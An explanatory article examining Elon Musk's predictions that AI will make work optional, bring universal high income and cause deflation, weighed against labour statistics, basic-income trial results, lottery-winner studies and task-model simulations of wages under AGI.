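# Elon Musk on AI, mass unemployment, universal high income and deflation

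## What Musk claims and the economic terms behind it

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX. He predicts that AI and robots will do nearly all the work people now do for pay, and says governments should then send everyone a "universal high income". The phrase adapts "universal basic income", an older proposal to give everyone regular cash payments without conditions. Musk also predicts that machines will produce so many goods and services that prices will fall, and he expects money to eventually become pointless.

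Musk has made these claims in pieces, across podcasts, interviews and posts on X, the social network he owns. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, an article about a 90-minute interview in July 2026, comes closest to having them all in one place. Laid end to end, they make a chain:

1. Machines become able to do all work.
2. People lose their jobs, or no longer need them.
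3. The government pays everyone a high income.
4. Output grows faster than the supply of money, so the payments cause no inflation and prices fall.
5. Money eventually stops mattering.

In the July interview, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. At that point, he said, "there really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", except possibly being human.

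Musk has said two different things about jobs. In November 2025 he said on the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post, that in less than 20 years, and perhaps in 10 or 15, work would be optional, much as growing vegetables is optional for anyone who can go to a store. In an April 2026 X post, reproduced in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), he wrote of "unemployment caused by AI" and proposed federal checks as the remedy. Someone with a comfortable income can choose to quit, but a worker whose employer replaces her with software loses her wage, and how bad that is depends on whether the check has arrived. Capable machines alone can cause unemployment, but they make work optional only if people have the payments or some other source of income.

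The last two claims concern prices and money. Musk told Kamath that output would outgrow the money supply, which would probably bring deflation, and that in the long run "money disappears as a concept". By July 2026 he was predicting that money would not matter by 2036, according to *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Most of these claims are forecasts, not advocacy. Musk told Kamath that AI and robotics at very large scale would come "with or without me", whether he liked it or not. Universal high income is different because a legislature would have to vote for it.

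### Where the chain can break

Any of these claims can fail while others hold, and it helps to see how.

Machines might master office work but stay clumsy with their hands. An AI would then draft the contract while a human plumber still fixed the leak, so only part of the workforce would be exposed. Or machines might become fully capable and people might go on working anyway. Semafor makes this second case, arguing that humans have never used new tools to keep life as it was, and that they will find new things to do and value. That is a fair reading of history, but it doesn't quite answer Musk's claim. If AI really does everything better, it will do the new things better too, and paid human work will survive only where machines are too costly or where customers want a person, as they might in a theater.

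If the jobs do disappear, governments will still have to choose whether to pay people. Lichtenberg reports that Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor about as optimistic about AI as Musk, qualified Musk's prediction by saying that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance." In *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being* (Rogelberg, 2026), Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, worries that the people who gain from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Musk also said in the July interview that humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years. A government that mails checks to its citizens is under human control, and in the part of the conversation where he made the prediction, he did not explain who would run it.

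Musk makes two different claims about prices. The April post contains the weaker one, that there "will not be inflation". Musk made the stronger one, that prices would fall, to both Kamath and The Economist. If prices stayed flat, only the weaker claim would be true. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has long written on basic income, allows that even the no-inflation forecast is possible but calls it naive and "wishful thinking". Reason accepts that AI will push prices down but still rejects the proposal.

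Musk's own comments give a reason to doubt that money will disappear. He told Kamath that energy is "the true currency" and that power generation would probably serve as the de facto one. But if energy remains scarce enough to act as a currency, a person who wants something that uses a lot of it has to give up something else, so there would still be prices, whatever the unit. Kamath also asked what people would compete for once everyone had enough, since so much of what they want is relative. Musk said he wasn't exactly sure.

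A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than it seems when told as a story. If, for example, each of the five claims had an 80 percent chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance of all five coming true would be about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Musk does hedge. He calls abundance the "most likely outcome", makes an exception for a world war, and says the risk from AI and robots is "not zero".

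Musk's predictions don't have to come true in a particular order. A government could start paying everyone tomorrow, without any robots, and prices could fall while most people still had jobs. But the order affects who gets hurt. If the job losses come five years before the payments, many people will spend those years without an income, even if everything Musk predicts eventually happens.

### Jobs, output and who gets the income

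Official unemployment doesn't include everyone without a job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, the United States surveys about 60,000 households a month and counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start work now. Reading job advertisements doesn't count as actively looking, but workers waiting for recall from a temporary layoff count as unemployed even if they aren't looking. The labor force consists only of the employed and the unemployed, so it excludes a teenager who is thinking about looking for work but hasn't started. Any paid work during the survey week makes a person employed, so a waiter whose hours shrink to one shift a week still counts as having a job.

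This matters for Musk's forecast because the same job losses can produce very different unemployment rates, depending on how many people keep looking for work. In a labor force of 100 people, with 95 employed and 5 looking, the rate is 5 percent. If machines take 40 of the jobs and all 40 people look for new ones, the rate rises to 45 percent. If those 40 people instead live on government checks and stop looking, the labor force shrinks to 60, with 55 employed and 5 looking, and the rate is about 8 percent. If nobody works or looks for work, the rate is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

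Other measures would show the change. The labor force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would drop sharply in the second case. The textbook publisher OpenStax uses "hidden unemployment" for people the headline rate misses, including discouraged workers, who have given up looking, and the underemployed, such as a finance graduate working as a sales clerk.

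Productivity usually means output per hour of work. If a baker makes 20 loaves an hour and a better oven lets her make 40, her productivity has doubled. Whether the bakery then needs fewer bakers depends on how many more loaves it can sell at a lower price, which is why productivity and employment have often risen together. As an economy nears full automation, human hours approach zero, so output per human hour rises without limit and is no longer much of a guide to how people live.

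The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, is more useful for that. If a café has $1,000 left after paying for beans, milk and other supplies, and $600 of that goes to the staff, labor's share is 60 percent. If a machine replaces the staff, the $600 goes to whoever owns the café or leases out the machine. The café may sell as much coffee as before, but the former staff have no claim on the income unless they own part of the business or the government taxes the owner and passes the money on. Musk's universal high income is meant to replace that lost pay, and the more completely his first two claims come true, the more pay it would have to replace.

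### Prices, money and the size of a check

Inflation is a rise in the general level of prices. If a family's usual basket of purchases cost $100 last year and costs $103 now, inflation is 3 percent, about the US rate when Musk spoke to Kamath. If the basket rises to $104 the next year, prices are still rising, but more slowly, which economists call disinflation. If it instead falls to $102, that is deflation. A cheaper television in a year when rent and food go up is none of these, since only one price has fallen. People often confuse disinflation with deflation, and the difference is most of what separates Musk from more conventional forecasters. He expects deflation, while the views on AI that Fortune (2025) gathered that December leaned towards disinflation.

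The money supply is the stock of money that the public holds. The usual American measure, M2, includes cash, bank deposits and retail money funds, but not houses or shares. Whether a government payment adds to the money supply depends on how the government finances it. Taxing one household $100 to pay another leaves the supply unchanged, while creating the $100 increases it. Musk has not settled on either method. He told The Economist that he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax", and also that governments should simply "issue people cheques", because deflation would be a bigger problem than inflation. When he argues that newly created money would do no harm, he compares the growth of money with the growth of output but leaves out how quickly people spend.

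Nominal amounts are in current dollars, and real amounts are adjusted for price changes. A worker who gets a 3 percent raise in a year of 3 percent inflation has higher nominal pay, but her real pay is flat because she can buy only what she could before. Debts are fixed in nominal terms, so falling prices increase their real burden, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in a February article on the national debt. If wages and prices both fall by a tenth, a household with $5,000 a month in pay and a $1,500 mortgage payment can afford groceries as easily as before, but the mortgage payment is still $1,500, which is now a third of its income instead of 30 percent.

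That distinction also affects what counts as a "high" income. Supporters of a basic income usually mean something near subsistence, enough perhaps for a room in a shared apartment and the weekly groceries. A high income would cover a good house, holidays and the best doctors. Musk has never named a figure. He came closest to setting a standard at the White House in September 2026, when he said that everyone in the world could have better medical care than he has, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*.

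The government could provide a universal high income by sending large checks, or by sending modest ones while prices collapse. A check for $1,000 a month buys twice as much if everything costs half. Semafor reads Musk in the second way, with costs falling until everyone can afford the good life. The two approaches would require very different levels of government spending, but Musk has not given an amount, so it is unclear which he means.

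### Musk's stake and his record on dates

Musk stands to make a great deal of money if machines replace human labor, because his companies are building the machines. Tesla makes Optimus, a humanoid robot, and Rogelberg reports that Musk wants it to account for 80 percent of Tesla's value. For office work he has xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk holds more than 80 percent of the votes in the combined company. Its stock market listing in June briefly made him the first trillionaire, but Fortune (2026) calculated that by late July he had lost about $750 billion on paper.

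Musk's financial stake doesn't make his forecasts false, and he presumably knows more than most people about how well his robots work. But it is a reason to look for support outside his own statements and to notice where his economic arguments match his financial interests. For example, checks that the government can issue without raising taxes would cost the owners of AI companies less than checks funded by taxing them, even if Musk says he would pay.

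Musk's timelines are less reliable than the direction he predicts. He told Kamath in November 2025 that Optimus would "hopefully" start production at scale during 2026. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Tesla had begun early production on a line designed for a million robots a year, but Musk said it would need at least another year to reach that pace. He expected deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027. The robot's hands, AI and durability still needed work, and one stated aim was a robot that doesn't wear out after a month.

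The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, grants that Musk has built great companies and gets many important things right, but says that when Musk gives a timeline, "it means nothing." Lichtenberg quotes a commenter who says Musk is often right in the end but 10 to 15 years early.

Musk's dates don't fit together very well either. The outer limit he gave Kamath for work becoming optional falls in 2045. In June 2026 he said only that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future", and a few weeks later he gave the date as 2036. Taken literally, money could become irrelevant nine years before work becomes optional.

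## 2016 to 2024: from basic income to high income, and what cash trials found

For almost seven years, Musk said that automation would probably lead governments to pay everyone a basic income. In September 2023, he began calling it a high income.

### From CNBC to Tesla AI Day

Musk told CNBC on November 4, 2016, that there was "a pretty good chance" of a universal basic income "or something like that", according to the Basic Income Earth Network (2016), an international organization that promotes discussion of the idea. He added that he wasn't sure what else anyone would do. *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income* (Morris, 2016) reports that he also expected people to have more leisure and more time for "more complex things, more interesting things".

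Three months later, on February 13, 2017, Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai that universal basic income would be necessary, where before he had seen only a "pretty good chance" of it. He called mass unemployment "a massive social challenge", according to Bort (2017), in *Elon Musk says governments will have to introduce ‘universal basic income’*. His full answer, reprinted by the Basic Income Earth Network (2017), contains much of what he says today. He said robots would do nearly every job better than people, output would be "extremely high", and "almost everything will get very cheap". He stressed that these were predictions, not wishes. He thought paying people would be the easier part. "The much harder challenge is, how are people going to have meaning?" he said. Many people get their sense of purpose from a job, and he wondered whether they would feel useless if nobody needed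 their labor.

In August 2021, at Tesla AI Day, Musk announced the robot that became Optimus and said that in the future "physical work will be a choice", Business Insider reported. According to Inverse, he argued that the economy is at bottom labor, and that capital equipment is "just distilled labor". On this view, a forklift is the stored-up work of the miners, steelworkers and engineers who made it possible. If robots could do all of that work, including building more robots, the number of available people would no longer limit how much an economy can produce, and most people would no longer get their share of the output through wages. Musk concluded that a universal basic income would be needed in the long term, "but not right now", because the robot didn't work yet.

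He had set a similar condition in 2018, when he said universal income would be necessary "over time if AI takes over most human jobs", according to a CNN report on the website of the television station KVIA. So until 2021 he treated the payment as a remedy for a problem that did not yet exist.

### How "basic" became "high"

Musk introduced the new phrase on September 18, 2023, in a discussion of AI safety with Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. All Israel News reported that it took place at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California. According to Rev's transcript, *AI Safety Panel*, Netanyahu asked what would become of people without jobs. Musk compared the best outcome to heaven, where as far as he knew nobody has to work. "I wouldn't even call it universal basic income," he said; it was "probably universal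 high income". He called this the best case, not a forecast. In that case, the only scarce things would be those people chose to treat as special, such as a painting by a human artist.

Six weeks later, on November 2, he talked with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in London. In *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, Taylor (2023) quotes him as saying that "there will come a point where no job is needed", though people could still work for personal satisfaction. He was also more certain about income: "We won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income." He explained that AI would be "an equalizer, because everyone will have access to this".

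Musk spoke by video at the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024. Pringle (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’*, reports that he gave an 80 percent chance to a "benign scenario" in which "probably none of us will have a job" and everyone has a high income and all the goods and services they want. Anyone who liked working could do it as a hobby.

The forecast of abundance can't be what distinguishes a high income from a basic one, because Musk had already made that forecast in Dubai, where he paired it with a *basic* income. The London explanation doesn't settle the difference either, since access to a technology, even a brilliant free chatbot, isn't income that a tenant can use to pay rent.

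Scott Santens, a writer who campaigns for basic income, thinks universal high income is not different in kind from universal basic income. In *Universal Basic Income or Universal High Income?*, he points out that the Basic Income Earth Network's definition of a basic income doesn't specify an amount. "Basic" refers to a floor that people can build on with other income, so a payment of $100,000 a year would still be a basic income.

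Santens also suspects that Musk promises a high income because it is impossible today, which lets him put off the question of taxing people like him until robots have made everyone rich. Santens can't show that this is why Musk changed his wording, and Musk had also said "not right now" about a basic income. But Santens is right about the practical limit. The United States produced about $6,900 a month per person when he wrote in 2024, and no payment to everyone could exceed that even if it absorbed all the income in the country. A government could start a modest payment with today's economy, but if "high" means much more than that, machines would have to raise output first.

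Musk still worried about meaning after he began saying "high income" instead of "basic income". In Fremont he asked whether people would "live a life of hedonism" and admitted that he might be frustrated himself, wondering, "what am I supposed to do now?" In London he asked how people would find meaning with "a magic genie that can do everything you want", as The Irish News (2023) reported, though he also thought it was probably good for machines to take over dangerous and tedious jobs. In Paris he said that the real question would be "one of meaning". He tentatively suggested that, just as the thinking part of the brain works to keep the instinctive part happy, perhaps AI would serve humans, and people would give AI its purpose. That might explain why an AI would serve humans, but it doesn't explain how people who lose their jobs would find meaning.

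### What people did when they got cash

Brockman told the Fremont audience that OpenAI had run what he believed was "the world's most comprehensive UBI study". The trial closest to that description was then in its last weeks. In it, OpenResearch, a nonprofit, paid cash to people in Texas and Illinois. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million handed out, according to the University of Toronto, where one of the lead researchers works.

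Researchers have run many such trials. Four of the best known differ a good deal in whom they paid and how much:

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Length | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month | Two years, 2017–18 | Other people on the same unemployment benefits |
| Texas and Illinois (OpenResearch) | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month | Three years, 2020–23 | 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month |
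| Kenya (GiveDirectly) | Every adult in 195 villages | About $22.50 a month, or about $500 at once | Two or 12 years for the monthly payments | 100 villages without payments |
| Germany | 107 people aged 21 to 40 living alone | €1,200 a month | Three years, 2021–24 | 1,580 similar people without payments |

The Finnish trial was less a test of extra money than the others were, because recipients were already drawing unemployment benefits and the basic income replaced those with about the same amount. But they could keep the €560 if they found a job, so work paid better than before. Economists who studied the first year still found no clear increase in employment. In a survey, recipients reported more satisfaction with their lives and less mental strain than the comparison group, but fewer than a third of recipients answered, and satisfied people may have been more likely to reply.

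The OpenResearch trial did add to recipients' income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so $1,000 a month raised their income by around 40 percent. According to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, two thirds of the participants were women, more than half were parents and 58 percent had a job at the start. The $50 for the comparison group gave those people a reason to keep answering surveys, and an unusually high 96 percent of participants were still responding at the end.

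Recipients worked a little less. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimated that labor market participation fell by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week on average, and their partners cut back by about as much. For every dollar of cash, the recipient's own income from other sources fell by about 16 cents and the whole household's by about 28 cents. The effects grew over the three years.

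Supporters of basic income often hope that people will use the security to find better jobs, start companies or go back to school. Vivalt and colleagues searched thoroughly for these effects but found little evidence of them. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. Their spells without work were 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months, but the jobs that followed were no better. Younger recipients may have studied more, but the evidence was weak. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. This will disappoint anyone who wants the payments to raise output, but Musk's promises in 2016 included leisure, and people with more money have good reasons to want more of it.

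In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid for the trial, and more than two million people signed up. The researchers chose single people who lived alone and had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, so the payment raised their incomes by 46 to 110 percent. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients were as likely to have a job as the comparison group. WU Vienna, whose researchers took part, said in a 2026 statement, *Basic Income*, that both the public and academic experts had expected recipients to cut back on work much more than they did.

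The German and American results differ less than they appear to. German recipients reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, which is within the American range. With only 107 recipients, Bernhard and colleagues could rule out only employment effects larger than five percentage points in either direction, so they could not have reliably detected a four-point fall like the one in Texas and Illinois. Their data suggested that about 3 percent of recipients moved into part-time work and about 3 percent more enrolled in training or education.

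GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, tested something closer to a universal income in Kenya by paying every adult in participating villages. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that people there did not work less overall, though many moved from wage labor into their own small businesses. The same team had earlier found that the payments modestly reduced hunger, illness and depression in the first months of the pandemic. There is little reason to expect the same surge of small businesses in a rich country, because $500 can buy a Kenyan farmer the first stock for a shop but would not go nearly as far for a warehouse worker in Dallas.

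The newest overview, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), counts at least 122 pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 of them assigned the cash at random and have published results on employment. Across those 30, the average effect was a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the share of people with jobs. That average mixes small projects with large ones, so it isn't good evidence that cash gets people into work. In the OpenResearch trial, which had 1,000 recipients and checked its surveys against government earnings records, labor market participation clearly fell. Vivalt and colleagues note that those records seemed to show a larger drop in work than the surveys alone, which is a reason for caution about pilots that relied on surveys.

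How a government designs the payment can matter more than its size. Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos (2025), in *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy*, studied a program for poor families in Barcelona that reduced the payment as a family's other income rose. After two years, recipients were 22 percent less likely to work than the comparison group. They had two reasons to work less, because they had more money and lost part of the benefit with each extra euro they earned. The effect was weaker when the payment shrank more slowly. A universal payment would not shrink as people earned more, but the extra money would still give them a reason to work less.

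### Whether the money gave people purpose

The German and American trials had sharply different results on well-being. American recipients felt better in the first year, but by the second and third years they were back at the level of the comparison group. In its summary, OpenResearch stresses how much freedom the cash gave people but concedes that $1,000 a month could not fix chronic illness, a lack of childcare or the price of housing.

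The gains lasted in a German trial, described in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025). Compared with people who got no cash, recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, their mental health by 0.31 and their purpose in life by 0.25. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and a gain of 0.25 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. In March 2026 the team reported that the combined effect 18 months after the last payment was still almost as large as during the program.

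The gain in satisfaction with income, by contrast, was large at first, had roughly halved by the end of the program and then mostly vanished, as one would expect when people get used to extra money and then lose it. The other gains may have lasted because some of the recipients' savings and new habits outlived the payments. Recipients saved about a third of the cash, gave some away, slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends.

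There are two plausible explanations for why the same kind of payment helped Germans living alone but not low-income Texans. Bohmann and colleagues point out that the American money went to households with three members on average, so each person had less of it and less say over how to use it. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, while a Texan who spends her $1,000 on a hospital bill gains relief but little freedom. Neither trial was designed to separate these explanations, and the German result rests on about a tenth as many recipients as the American one.

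The 0.25 gain in purpose doesn't quite answer the worry Musk raised in Dubai, because he is asking about people who have money but have lost their jobs. About 94 percent of the German recipients were working for pay when the trial began, and they mostly kept working. Bohmann and colleagues think this probably helped, citing a long line of research in which a job gives people daily structure, social contact, status and a shared purpose, apart from the wage. The results are good evidence that cash can make life feel more meaningful to people who also have a job. A smaller limitation is that part of the gap opened because the comparison group's sense of purpose fell during the trial, and the effect is only weakly significant when the researchers compare the groups' answers directly instead of measuring changes since the start.

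### Lottery winners and larger sums

A thousand dollars a month is not a high income. To see how people respond to much larger sums, economists have studied lottery winners, since the amount each person wins is random.

Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001) surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s, when large prizes came as yearly installments, rather like a private basic income. Winners' earnings fell by about 11 cents for each dollar of yearly prize money. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) also found a modest effect in Swedish records. A $100,000 prize lowered the winner's earnings by roughly $1,100 a year, and the drop lasted. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger response in American tax data. They estimated that $100,000 of extra wealth cut a household's yearly earnings by about $2,300. When they spread the prize over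 the years, the drop was about 50 cents for each dollar of unearned income.

The estimates imply very different effects from a large payment. If a government paid a worker who earns $60,000 a year another $50,000 a year, her earnings would fall by $5,500 on average if the Massachusetts estimate held at that scale. Under Golosov's estimate, they would fall by $25,000, which might mean that she went part-time or that two in five people like her quit. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues placed the response in Texas and Illinois arguably above the Massachusetts and Swedish results and below Golosov's, but warned that differences in the size and timing of the payments make the comparison rough.

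Vivalt and colleagues note that lottery players may have higher incomes and a greater taste for risk than the people a government program would mostly help, that some of the lottery studies were small, and that Sweden's welfare system is very different from America's. Still, all three studies indicate that larger sums lead people to work less, but that most winners treat a job as more than a source of money.

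The lottery evidence on happiness is less consistent. Bohmann and colleagues review studies of lottery wins and find that winning improved mental health in some, made no difference in others and may have done harm in one. Life satisfaction rose in most of the studies they list. They suspect that a monthly payment does more good than a windfall because people can build it into their ordinary budget instead of having to manage a lump sum.

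### A whole economy paid at once

A lottery winner or a trial participant gets richer while the people around her do not. The German trial paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, far too few to affect wages or rents. Bernhard and colleagues say that the effects of a basic income on a larger scale are "harder to predict". A landlord has no reason to charge more because one tenant in the city has an extra €1,200 a month, but rents will probably rise if every tenant has it and the city builds no new apartments. Wages could rise if workers who can afford to turn down a bad job hold out for better pay, or fall if employers offer less because their staff have another income.

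Alaska comes closer to paying everyone. The state sends its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, cited by Bernhard and colleagues, found that the dividend had no effect on employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. That is reassuring about small universal payments, but the 2019 dividend was $1,606, less than a seventh of what OpenResearch paid in a year and too little to live on without working.

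Participants in the trials also knew when the money would stop. A cashier in Dallas who quit in the first year of a three-year payment had to consider how she would support herself in the fourth. She could expect to find another job, because wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly at the time. A permanent income might tempt more people to leave work. Lottery winners with enough money to last a lifetime don't have to plan for the money running out, but they too can usually go back to work if they get bored.

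Economists worry when recipients work less because output and tax revenue fall. In the future Musk described in London and Paris, there would be few jobs to go back to. If machines can do every job better and more cheaply, the economy loses almost nothing when a person stops working, and a four-point drop in participation is no longer a problem. But the payment would have to replace a household's wages, while the payments in Texas and Illinois only topped them up.

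The work effects matter most in the years before full automation, when machines have replaced accountants but hospitals still need nurses. A payment generous enough for the accountants could lead some nurses to stop working. Santens, who wants a basic income immediately, shares this worry. He doesn't want an economy in which a person without a job gets $50,000 and a doctor makes only $30,000 more. If Golosov's estimate is closer to the truth than the Massachusetts estimate, a government would have to raise the payment slowly, in line with what machines can do.

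Losing work might be easier on people's sense of meaning if everyone lost it together. The shame that unemployed people often feel today might fade, and their friends would be free during the day. But a lottery winner who quits has chosen to leave and can still think of herself as someone who could be useful. Musk's question in Dubai was about people who have no such choice because nobody needs their labor, and no cash trial has put a whole community in that position.

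## November 2025 to January 2026: "work will be optional" and the economics of full automation

Musk had spoken in London and Paris of a time when nobody would need a job, and by late 2025 he gave a timeline. On November 19, he told the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, "My prediction is that work will be optional," and said he expected this within 10 to 20 years. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, reports that he compared future jobs to sports and video games, which people take up for fun.

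Musk shared the stage with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. According to an informal transcript by Shimabukuro (2025), he conceded that there were no useful humanoid robots yet but expected Tesla to make the first. He also guessed that money would eventually become irrelevant, though Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* quotes him as adding that there would "still be constraints on power, electricity and mass." Those constraints matter a good deal for wages.

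Musk was less reassuring on Peter Diamandis's Moonshots podcast, released on January 6, 2026. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said desk jobs would go first because software can do them without a body. He thought AI could already do "probably half or more" of those jobs and that they survived mainly through inertia, which competition would end. He compared this to the skyscrapers full of people who once did calculations by hand, all of whom one laptop with a spreadsheet can now outperform. Nobody would want a person to calculate even one cell of that spreadsheet, he said, and in the same way "companies that are entirely AI will demolish companies that are not." He agreed with Diamandis that "the transition will be bumpy" and predicted social unrest and immense prosperity at the same time.

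Diamandis also asked who would have the money to buy everything the machines made. Musk replied, "don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement," and said saving wouldn't matter in 10 or 20 years. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 percent of American adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses.

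At Davos on January 22, Musk told Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, that there would be more robots than people. "You can't have work that has to be done and amazing abundance for all," he said, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. When Fink asked whether the gains would be broad or narrow, Musk said he expected them to be broad because AI companies would seek as many customers as they could. Customers need an income, but Musk did not mention universal high income at Davos.

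His dates from these three appearances mostly agree:

| Prediction | Forum, November 2025 | Moonshots, January 2026 | Davos, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches or surpasses any person | No date | 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| AI surpasses all people combined | No date | By 2030 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Humanoid robots | None useful yet | Better than the best surgeons in three or four years | On sale to the public by the end of 2027 |
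| Work or savings stop mattering | Work optional in 10 to 20 years | Retirement savings irrelevant in 10 or 20 years | "I don't know what's going to happen in 10 years" |

The gap of 5 to 15 years between an AI smarter than humanity and the end of necessary work makes sense, since Musk expects companies to adopt AI slowly and physical jobs to remain until robots can do them. The Davos remark is harder to reconcile with his other statements. A person can be unsure about 2036 and still expect most jobs to disappear eventually, but such an uncertain forecast is a poor basis for telling people not to save.

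### How automation can raise wages and then sink them

Economists have long studied why machines that replace workers often leave workers as a group better paid. They often use the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in papers from 2018 on. In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and machines take over one task at a time.

Suppose an accountant spends two hours on a tax return entering figures and two hours giving advice. When software does the data entry, each return needs half as much human time. This displacement effect, on its own, lowers the demand for accountants. But the return is now cheaper to produce. If the firm cuts its price and attracts twice as many clients, it needs as many hours of human work as before, all spent on advice. Clients who pay less also have money left for restaurants and repairs, which creates work elsewhere. Economists call the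 gain from cheaper production the productivity effect. Technology also creates new tasks, such as writing instructions for AI systems. The people in Musk's skyscrapers could look for other work because a spreadsheet did only one of the things that people can do.

Problems arise when machines can do nearly everything, and *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) adapts the task model to that case. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. Its model divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Adding up figures needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

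If machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, and the workforce L concentrates on the rest, each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labor. When machines go from 50 to 51 percent of tasks, displaced workers move into the remaining tasks and raise the labor in each by only 2 percent. Going from 98 to 99 percent doubles the labor in each. The productivity effect also weakens, because the economy has to spread its machines over more tasks. Workers keep a wage premium only while each automated task has more capital than each human task has labor, or K/Φ > L/(1 − Φ), where K is the stock of machines and other capital.

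Wages can switch abruptly from rising to falling. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor, and the tasks depend strongly on one another. Total wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent. Workers in that economy could not predict the fall from their past raises.

New tasks don't necessarily keep people employed. Writing instructions for an AI is a new job, but Korinek and Suh point out that it recombines old abilities, such as deciding what one wants, drafting a text and judging the result. A machine with all those abilities can do the new job as soon as the job exists.

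### A race between automation and investment

Over time, however, people save and build more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, just as an extra truck makes a driver more valuable. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation pushes workers into fewer tasks and how fast investment raises the value of those tasks.

The speed of automation matters even if some tasks always stay human. With the values used in Korinek and Suh's simulations, their formulas imply that faster automation is good for wages until machines take over about 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Beyond that, wage growth slows. Above about 18 percent a year, wages collapse, because workers lose tasks faster than the economy can build the machines that would make their other work more valuable.

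Korinek and Suh simulated four futures:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 percent of the remaining tasks more each year, without ever reaching all of them | They rise with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about three years |
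| Bout of automation | Many tasks very quickly, but a long tail stays human | They collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year |

Musk's timeline of 10 to 20 years falls between the two AGI scenarios. In both, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, enough to double about every four years, which is the abundance Musk describes. But wages end up nearly two thirds below their starting level and stay there. They fall even before machines can do every task. Korinek notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that rapid automation can lower wages even if full automation never happens.

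The simulations also cast doubt on Musk's claim at Davos that necessary work and abundance for all can't coexist. In the business-as-usual scenario, wages keep up with output because some work still needs a person. Musk's spreadsheet comparison assumes that the software could fill in the last cell. If it couldn't, the whole spreadsheet would depend on someone who could, and that person could charge a great deal. Musk has a point that only people with the right skills might benefit. But once no work needs people, the gains have to be distributed by some means other than wages.

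These are simulations, not forecasts, and the model leaves out unemployment and unequal ownership, which both matter for Musk's prediction. Wages adjust until everyone who offers labor has work, so no one can be unemployed. A single typical household supplies the labor and owns the machines. It gets richer when wages collapse because it collects the profits, whereas a real warehouse worker without shares would lose most of her pay.

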